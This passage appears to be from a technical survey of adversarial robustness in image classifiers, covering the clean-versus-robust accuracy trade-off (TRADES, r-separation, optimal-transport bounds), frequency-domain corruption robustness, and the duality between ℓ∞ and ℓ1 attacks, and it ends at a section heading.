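The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. A network with 85% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 28%.

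The identity by itself does not force a trade-off, since a better classifier could reduce both parts. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

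TRADES trains a network f to minimize the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where the maximum is over all permitted changes of the image x into x′. The first term measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The second measures how much an attacker can change the output, whether or not that output is correct. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training has a single term, which compares the output on the attacked image with the label. Splitting the loss lets the designer choose the weight 1/λ. A higher weight pushes the decision boundary farther from the training images, even if some of them end up on the wrong side.

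Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

The first doubling of the weight raises robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2. Raising the weight from 4 to 5 adds less than half a point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by more than one point. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

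The curve also depends on the training method. In a larger network, Mądry and colleagues' method gave 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. TRADES with a weight of 1 did better on both, with 88.6% and 49.1% in the same type of network. Some of the accuracy lost in Mądry and colleagues' network was therefore a side effect of their method rather than the result of any limit. The robust accuracies were measured against an attack of 20 gradient steps, so stronger attacks might lower them.

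*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks, none of them adversarially trained, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is half that needed for one with 70%. This correlation among ordinary networks doesn't show how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust.

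### Exact curves for linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the best accuracy achievable at each level of robustness in linear regression. For neural networks, researchers can only measure the combinations of accuracy and robustness that some training method reaches.

The task is to predict a number y from a list of features x. The true relationship is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + noise, where ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient in θ₀. The features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The predictor is ⟨x, θ⟩ for some list of coefficients θ, and the attacker can move x by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The most damaging attack moves x along the direction of θ, which increases the size of the error by ε times the length of θ. The error without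 an attack is lowest when θ equals θ₀, but a shorter θ reduces the error an attacker can add.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromises are all copies of θ₀ with every coefficient shrunk by the same factor c. Suppose that the noise and the signal ⟨x, θ₀⟩ both have a variance of 1 in suitable units, and that ε is 0.5. Their formulas then give

clean error = 1 + (1 − c)²

and

error under attack = clean error + 0.80 × c × √(clean error) + 0.25 × c²,

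where both errors are averages of the squared error.

| Shrinking factor c | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the coefficients by a tenth raises the clean error by 1% and reduces the error under attack by 6%. Shrinking them further, from 0.65 to 0.52, raises the clean error by 10% and reduces the error under attack by only 1%. No linear predictor can have lower errors on both measures than a point on the curve this shrinking traces. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 follow a similar pattern, in which the first gains in robustness raise the clean error only a little and later gains raise it more.

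The curve depends on the attacker's budget, the amount of noise and the strength of the signal. With any noise, even a tiny budget creates a trade-off. Without noise, the formulas imply that the true coefficients are best on both measures as long as ε is below √(2/π), or about 0.80. Noise plays a similar role in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the trade-off requires a first feature that is sometimes wrong.

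These curves assume unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also calculated the curves for adversarial training with limited data, which depend on the number of training examples per coefficient. When that number is small, both errors can be well above the best possible values, and as it grows, the curve approaches the optimum. So a trade-off measured in a trained model can look worse than the one the task imposes.

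### The reply: separated classes

Yang and colleagues asked whether real image datasets force any trade-off. They call data r-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart. In such data, an attacker who can move each image by less than r cannot turn images from two different classes into the same image.

They prove that for any r-separated distribution, some classifier labels every input correctly and keeps the correct label under every change smaller than r. The classifier's scores also have a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, meaning that within a distance r of any input that can occur, they change by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

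The proof constructs the classifier from a score for each class. The score fᵢ(x) for class i is the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

1. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that amount. Each score therefore changes by at most the distance moved divided by r, which gives the limit on steepness.
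2. If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0. Members of every other class are at least 2r away, so all the other scores are at least 2.
3. If an attacker moves x by less than r, each score changes by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the classifier still picks y.

Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of animals in a few broad classes. The table compares the distance between the closest two training images from different classes with a typical attack budget. The theorem covers changes of up to half that distance, so the last column divides half the distance by the budget.

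| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training pair | Closest test image to a training image of another class | Protected radius divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images. The three were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. The Restricted ImageNet figure also leaves out a handful of images. Even the larger MNIST budget of 0.3, which many papers use, is below the protected radius of 0.37.

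Yang and colleagues point out that Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is not r-separated for any r, because its first feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of the weak features overlap. They conclude that the trade-off in deep learning "is not inherent" and comes from current training methods.

### The least possible error on a set of images

Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, gives a more general way to ask the same question. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used it to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes.

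Two images of different classes conflict if an attacker can turn both into the same image. No classifier can be right about both under attack. A computer pairs up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image only once, and every pair forces at least one error. With 2,000 images in each class and 400 such pairs, any classifier makes at least 400 errors on 4,000 images, so its robust error is at least 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves the minimum, so the bound is exact for that set of images. Unlike r-separation, the method still gives a useful answer when a few images conflict.

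They applied it to classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, which in MNIST are the digits 3 and 7. Under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, the minimum error was zero for almost every budget below 0.5, the point at which an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10 the minimum was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget, but existing defences had worked only up to 0.1. With ℓ2 budgets, the trained networks' errors were above the minimum, and adversarial training failed completely beyond 3.8 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

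Bhagoji and colleagues also solved a case in which whether there is a trade-off depends on the shape of the attack. Each class follows a multidimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Under an ℓ2 attack, the same linear classifier is best at every budget, so clean and robust accuracy don't conflict. They can conflict under an ℓ∞ attack, because the attacker can erase every feature whose class mean is smaller than the budget.

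Suppose one feature has a mean of ±2, a hundred others have means of ±0.2, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. The classifier with the lowest clean error uses all of them and is wrong on 0.2% of clean inputs. Its error rises to 10.2% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.2. The best classifier against this attack uses only the first feature. It has a lower error under attack, 3.6%, but a higher clean error, 2.3%.

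Later papers extended the bounds. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derived explicit bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, went from two classes to any number. With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can make identical is not enough to determine the lowest possible robust error. For example, if an attacker can make any two of three equally common images from different classes identical, the lowest possible robust error is two thirds when the attacker can also turn all three into one image, and one half otherwise.

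Dai and colleagues write all such conflicts as constraints in a linear program, an optimization problem whose solution gives the minimum error. They found that trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two. The full program can become too large to solve, and *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) offers a faster way to compute lower bounds on the error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to measures of error other than a simple count of right and wrong answers.

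### Samples and distributions

The theorem about r-separated data requires every image that could occur to be far from every image of another class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that any close pairs must be rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

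The artificial task from 2018 shows that this gap is serious. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from it, with the 10,000 weak features used above. Any two examples differ in 10,000 noisy numbers, and the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest difference. The closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, so the sample would be r-separated with r = 2, over 30 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. New test examples would be just as far from the training examples, and the optimal-transport bound for the sample would be zero. The measurements that Yang and colleagues made on real images would therefore give the same reassuring result on this task, even though it is proven that no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on it can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

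The classifier in their proof also requires knowledge of the full extent of each class. With only the training examples, it labels a new input by its nearest neighbour among them. On the artificial task this would be little better than chance, because the noise in the features obscures the small difference between the classes.

A positive optimal-transport bound from a sample is evidence of a real limit, but a bound of zero does not rule one out. This is because the best classifier for a sample can fit that sample's chance features, so the minimum error on a sample is on average no higher than the minimum on the distribution. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a three-class case in which data that closely resemble the true distribution can still give the wrong minimum. The lowest possible error is one third when the third class lies slightly beyond the attacker's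 reach, and two thirds when it lies just within reach.

Yang and colleagues' results do refute a simpler explanation of the trade-off, that images in these datasets are so close together that an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Human vision gives another reason to doubt that robustness requires a large loss of accuracy. A change of 8/255 in each pixel is barely visible, so people who recognize a cat in a clear photograph will still recognize it after the attack. A robust rule therefore exists for such images, even if no network has learned it.

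But some images may be recognizable only by faint patterns that an attacker can erase. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a real trade-off might affect only the last few points of clean accuracy, far fewer than the 12.6 points their CIFAR-10 network lost.

### What training finds

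Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on its training images and on new ones.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.8 | 93.5 |
| Test images | 83.5 | 43.5 |

The network was largely accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, as we would expect from the theorem. Most of the loss appeared on new images. An ordinarily trained network of the same type classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, so adversarial training made it harder to learn rules that carry over to new images.

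Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and often helps it handle new data. On SVHN, with TRADES at a weight of 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a weight of 6, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points while robust accuracy fell by 0.4. These experiments used a fairly weak attack of ten gradient steps. They are good evidence that some of the measured loss of accuracy comes from the training method, but clean accuracy stayed below that of the ordinary networks. More data and larger networks also change the size of the loss.

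Researchers are still proposing ways around the trade-off. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train a network one layer at a time, adjusting how far apart each layer places images of different classes compared with images of the same class. They report a better balance between accuracy and robustness than with ordinary training. But they tested it mainly against random noise and a single-step gradient attack, on MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. Many defences have resisted such attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

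### Clean and robust accuracy on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public ranking of published defences, tested with AutoAttack under shared perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, neighbouring entries often differ in ways that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy does not explain. In a copy of the ranking on Nicholas Carlini's website, titled *Initial Query*, a 2019 defence that uses extra unlabelled images has 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy. A defence two places lower is worse on both, with 86.1% and 58.1%.

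The loss of clean accuracy has become much smaller since 2018. HyperAI's list of published results, *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, includes a classifier that mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its clean accuracy is 95.2%, about the same as the 95.3% of the undefended network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2019. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.1%, close to the 66.5% that Scionis and colleagues measured for another ℓ∞-trained classifier in 2026. The comparison with the 2019 network somewhat understates the loss of clean accuracy, because undefended networks have also improved since then.

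In TRADES's terms, the mixed classifier has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 27.1%. The boundary error is the share of test images that the classifier gets right until an attacker changes them.

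## Robustness to noise, blur and fog: the frequency experiments of 2019

Bode's integral adds up a feedback loop's sensitivity over all frequencies. Images can also be broken down into frequencies, and in 2019 Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive image classifiers are to each one. Their results are the closest parallel in machine learning to Bode's setting. Noise training and adversarial training made networks less sensitive at high frequencies and more sensitive at the lowest ones, which is the pattern a waterbed effect would produce. But two of their other experiments don't fit that pattern.

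### Frequencies in an image

Any greyscale image is a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave of light and dark running in some direction. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the finest stripes alternate every pixel, making 16 cycles. Counting all directions, it contains about 500 different patterns.

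Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, where energy means the sum of squared values, which by Parseval's identity is the same over pixels or frequencies. Random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones.

Networks can recognize objects using only the low or only the high frequencies of an image. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy on the 1,000-class task was above 30% with only low frequencies left, although the images looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% when the images kept only high frequencies, in which people could hardly see anything. Training on noisy images makes the high-frequency cues unreliable, so a network may learn to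 depend more on the low-frequency ones, which fog disturbs.

### The Fourier heat map

To test one frequency at a time, Yin and colleagues changed each image X to

X′ = X + r v U.

U is a single striped pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v is the size of the change, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They added the pattern to each colour channel separately, recorded the network's error rate, and repeated this for every pattern, keeping v fixed. The result is a Fourier heat map, a square grid whose colours show the error rate at each frequency, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

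The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 images and a v of 4, which changes a typical pixel by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise (random noise that follows a bell curve) greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but the networks trained in these ways did slightly worse than the ordinary one at the lowest frequencies. The gap grew when the noise was stronger and limited to a narrow band around the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network's error rate was then less than half that of the other two.

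The map only partly resembles a plot of the sensitivity function. The gains cover most of the grid, and the losses cover only a small patch in the middle. The map also shows error rates, which can't exceed 100% and don't measure how much the network amplifies a disturbance, so equal areas on the map have no special meaning.

### Fifteen corruptions

Yin and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies common image corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set. Their version has 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the severity levels. AutoAugment is the learned mixture of image transformations introduced earlier.

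| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

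Adversarial training raised accuracy on glass blur by 23 points and lowered it on fog by 17. Noise training lowered accuracy by 25 points when the contrast changed. Both methods raised average accuracy across the 15 corruptions, although noise training lowered accuracy on six of them and adversarial training lowered it on seven.

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how we average the errors. The benchmark's standard score, the mean corruption error, divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate before averaging. By this measure, the adversarially trained network was 8% worse than the ordinary one. Adversarial training nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10.0% to 27.4%, which outweighed halving it on glass blur. Noise training improved the same score by only 2%.

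The pattern also appears on ImageNet. Noise training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on images with fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Yin and colleagues found similar effects without noise training when they trained and tested a network on images without high frequencies. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 41.9% to 60.0%, and accuracy on fog fell to 40.3%. Removing the lowest frequencies instead had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog to 64.6% and lowering it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy on every corruption, including fog.

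Later work supports the explanation that networks do badly in fog because they rely on low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which texture should determine the label. Even light fog reduced accuracy on these tasks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

### Training on fog-shaped noise

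The heat map is an incomplete measure of a network's robustness, because training a network to resist low-frequency noise does not necessarily protect it from fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and added it to the training images. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as they had hoped, but accuracy in fog fell at every severity.

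| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

In a linear feedback loop, the sensitivity function at each frequency determines the response to every disturbance. A neural network is nonlinear, and its response to single patterns didn't predict its response to fog, which combines many such patterns in a particular arrangement. So even if some law fixed the total on a heat map, that law wouldn't determine how well the network handles real fog.

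Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph. That may explain why the fog-noise training failed, but other training at low frequencies has worked. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) continued training a network on images with altered contrast. Its accuracy improved on images with fog, frost, changed brightness and some kinds of noise, but fell on blurred images and stayed the same on clean ones.

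### AutoAugment and the missing loss

AutoAugment's designers tuned it for clean accuracy, not robustness. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark tests those corruptions. The network trained with AutoAugment still beat the ordinary one on clean images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions. The exception was pixelation, where it was 2.5 points worse. On ImageNet, AutoAugment improved accuracy on clean images and on 11 of 12 corruptions, but reduced it by 2.7 points on zoom blur.

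AutoAugment's heat map shows some frequencies at which the network got worse, and Yin and colleagues warn that it "is not strictly more robust than the baseline". The losses could have moved to frequencies that the benchmark doesn't test, but a fixed total would require them to balance the gains.

We can make a rough check with the CIFAR-10-C results. Bode's theorem adds up logarithms, so the nearest equivalent is to divide a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the total were fixed, the geometric mean of the ratios would be 1 for every network. It is 0.93 for adversarial training, 0.76 for Gaussian noise training and 0.60 for AutoAugment. These results don't support a conservation law, but they can't rule out every such law, because the fifteen corruptions are an arbitrary sample of all possible image changes.

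A comparison of training algorithms gives similar evidence. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at a common rate, while adaptive methods give each weight its own rate. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are much less sensitive to noise at higher frequencies, which matter little for the correct label. Networks trained by the two approaches respond similarly to noise in the lowest frequency band, so the lower sensitivity at higher frequencies did not come with higher sensitivity there.

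In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) use theory and experiments to argue that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, are more sensitive to some frequencies than others because of the mix of frequencies in natural photographs. On this account, the frequency profile depends on the training data, which a designer can change.

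### Attacks at chosen frequencies

Testing a network on fog and noise doesn't show how it handles the worst change at a given frequency, because neither is designed to fool it. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, limited an attacker to chosen frequencies. They tested ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition, all built around an adversarially trained network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 on the perturbation.

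The adversarially trained network did much better than an undefended one against an attacker who could use every frequency, but the two were about equally vulnerable to an attacker limited to the lowest 18% or so. This result shows a gap in the defence but not a waterbed effect, because adversarial training left the network unprotected at low frequencies without making it clearly worse there. Sharma and colleagues didn't find the same weakness on CIFAR-10, and they think its images are too small to contain a wide enough range of frequencies.

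Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks at one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency attacks. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports a similar shift on CIFAR-10 after swapping frequency bands between clean and attacked images. But on ImageNet and a smaller version of it, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency.

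That seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' result on ImageNet, but the two studies used different networks and training methods, and Maiya and colleagues allowed perturbations of only 4/255 on ImageNet. An ordinary network also scores so badly under attack that a defence could hardly do worse. So the improvement across the spectrum is good evidence that adversarial training protects ImageNet networks against small attacks at low frequencies, but it isn't evidence about accuracy in fog.

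Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against attacks limited to particular frequencies. Training against low-frequency attacks protected against such attacks on every dataset. On ImageNet, giving low frequencies more weight during training raised robust accuracy, up to a point, and lowered clean accuracy. The balance between clean and robust accuracy therefore depends partly on which frequencies the training attacks use.

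### Changing the frequency bias directly

Noise training and adversarial training change many things about a network at once. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tried to change only the frequencies a network relies on. They took the Jacobian, here a map of how much the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly, split it into frequencies, and added a term to the training loss that rewards either low or high ones.

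The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first three networks had adversarial training with a single-step attack, and the last two had ordinary training.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, pushed towards high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 62.9 |
| Single-step | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Single-step, pushed towards low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 76.6 |
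| Ordinary | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary, pushed towards low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 54.3 |

The first three rows look most like a waterbed. As the push moved from high to low frequencies, accuracy with noise rose by 14 points and accuracy in fog fell by 11. Neighbouring rows differ by little more than repeated runs do, but the first and third rows differ by much more. However, the networks also differ in adversarial robustness. Single-step training alone left the network with almost no robustness to a stronger attack, and the push towards low frequencies raised accuracy under that attack to 46.3%. The loss in fog may therefore be partly a result of greater adversarial robustness.

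With ordinary training, the same intervention raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by nearly 6 points without lowering it in fog or on clean images. Chan and colleagues found that accuracy improved on 14 of 19 corruptions. The small drop on contrast is about the size of the variation between runs.

Favouring low frequencies doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that L2 regularization, a common penalty on large weights, made networks less sensitive to high frequencies. These networks coped better than the baseline with lost resolution, but their performance fell faster under Gaussian noise. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that a method favouring low frequencies raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy in fog by about 2 points.

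Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, used wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns that split an image into coarse and fine parts while keeping track of where they occur. They averaged the coarse and fine parts inside an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.3%, the same as for the best comparable method. Accuracy against the strongest attack reported for both methods was 51.8%, compared with 51.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The method avoided a loss of clean accuracy, but it gained too little robustness for such a loss to be expected.

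### Combining two specialists

If one network handles noise well and another handles fog well, averaging their predictions might keep both strengths. Saikia and colleagues made two specialists from a network trained on varied image transformations. They trained the high-frequency specialist on noisy and blurred images, with a penalty on abrupt changes in its first layer's output, and the low-frequency specialist on images with altered contrast. The table gives error rates in per cent on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

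| Network | Clean error | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| High-frequency specialist | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Low-frequency specialist | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| Average of the two specialists | 11.7 | 25.9 |
| Average of two networks trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |

The high-frequency specialist made more errors on clean images, but the average of the two specialists did not, and it made fewer errors than either on corrupted images. Averaging almost any two networks tends to help, as the last row shows, but the specialists gained more on corrupted images. On the full ImageNet, the method reduced clean error from 23.9% for the standard network to 22.7%, and mean corruption error from 76.7 to 47.9. On road photographs, it reduced the error rate from 26.3% to 17.7% in real fog and from 5.3% to 4.7% in clear weather.

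The average of two networks is itself a larger neural network. The large losses in fog are best explained as a side effect of particular training methods, because this larger network and AutoAugment both gain robustness to noise without them. These results are also strong evidence against a fixed total of errors, at least for the errors that the benchmarks measure.

AutoAugment doesn't rule out a lower bound, because it handles shot noise less well than noise training does. Yin and colleagues came closer to combining robustness to noise and fog by training networks on all the corruptions except the one they would test, with separate networks for each severity. The networks trained without fog scored 90.6% on it, slightly better than ordinary training. Those trained without shot noise scored 93.4% on it, better than Gaussian noise training. The networks tested on fog had trained on shot noise,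 so they probably scored at least as high on shot noise, though Yin and colleagues don't report that figure. Any bound that forces a trade-off between noise and fog on CIFAR-10 would therefore probably have to allow this combination of scores, and nobody has proved such a bound.

### Pretrained vision models

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and their captions, is one of the large pretrained networks that many current systems start from. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares CLIP's first layer before and after adversarial training. The training made the layer amplify low frequencies and suppress high ones, so the bias that Yin and colleagues found in 2019 still appears in a much larger model. This bias alone doesn't show that CLIP loses accuracy in fog.

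Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, measured both accuracy and the frequency bias in networks trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet with DINOv2, a method for learning from unlabelled images. In one experiment they trained with Gaussian noise added to a random square patch of each image. Accuracy with Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, accuracy in fog from 38.4% to 40.2%, and clean accuracy from 73.5% to 74.1%. The losses were at most 2 points, mostly on blurred images. Noise training on whole images had lowered the fog accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ImageNet network by 10 points, so leaving part of each image clean may be enough to avoid that loss, although the networks and training methods also differ.

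Zhang and colleagues then combined the noise patches with a training schedule that begins with small, coarse images and ends with full-sized ones. Accuracy was higher than a standard DINOv2 network's by 25 points with Gaussian noise, 5 with changed contrast and 1 in fog. It was 0.2 points lower on clean images, and the largest loss was 2.6 points, on pixelated images. The heat map improved at low frequencies but worsened in a band between middle and high frequencies.

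Gradually increasing the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images, to mimic how infants' sight develops, also avoids some of the drawbacks of adversarial training. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks trained this way match or beat adversarially trained ones on most corruptions, but not on JPEG compression.

These gains may not carry over to larger networks. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a bigger network and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it cut training time by more than a third, but corruption error was almost the same as for standard DINOv2 (56.7% compared with 56.5%), and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. Because corruption error is an average over different corruptions, losses on others could have cancelled a gain on noise.

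## Robustness to two kinds of attack: the theorem and experiments of 2019

A network that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that on one artificial task no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They then trained networks on images against several attacks at once. The networks lost some robustness, but much less than on the artificial task.

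### The linear case

The conflict is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks a class by the sign of the total. The total is s = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of features. To change the class, an attacker has to push s to zero.

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack changes every feature by ε in the harmful direction. This moves s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. With an ℓ1 budget of ε, the best attack spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. This moves s by ε times that weight, which is the ℓ∞ norm of w. The distances from x to the decision boundary are therefore

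ℓ∞ distance = |s| / ‖w‖₁ and ℓ1 distance = |s| / ‖w‖∞.

Mathematicians call ℓ1 and ℓ∞ dual norms because of this exchange. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the ℓ2 distance is |s| / ‖w‖₂.

The square of ‖w‖₂ is the sum of the squared weights. Replacing one factor in each square by the largest weight can only increase the sum, so ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖∞ × ‖w‖₁. It follows that

(ℓ∞ distance) × (ℓ1 distance) ≤ (ℓ2 distance)².

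The table shows three classifiers with 100 features each. In each, s is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is 1, so the product can't exceed 1.

| Weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| One weight of 0.71, 99 of 0.071 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

Moving from one large weight to 100 equal ones cuts the ℓ∞ distance tenfold and raises the ℓ1 distance tenfold. This waterbed effect holds only at the limit. The third classifier is well below that limit, and four weights of 0.5 would beat it on both measures, with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ1 distance of 2.

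A classifier can also gain on both measures by increasing its ℓ2 distance. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the data determine the maximum ℓ2 distance between such a boundary and the nearest example. The square of that maximum is an upper limit on the product for every linear classifier. A classifier whose product is far below this limit can become more robust to both attacks at once.

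### Choosing a penalty for the expected attack

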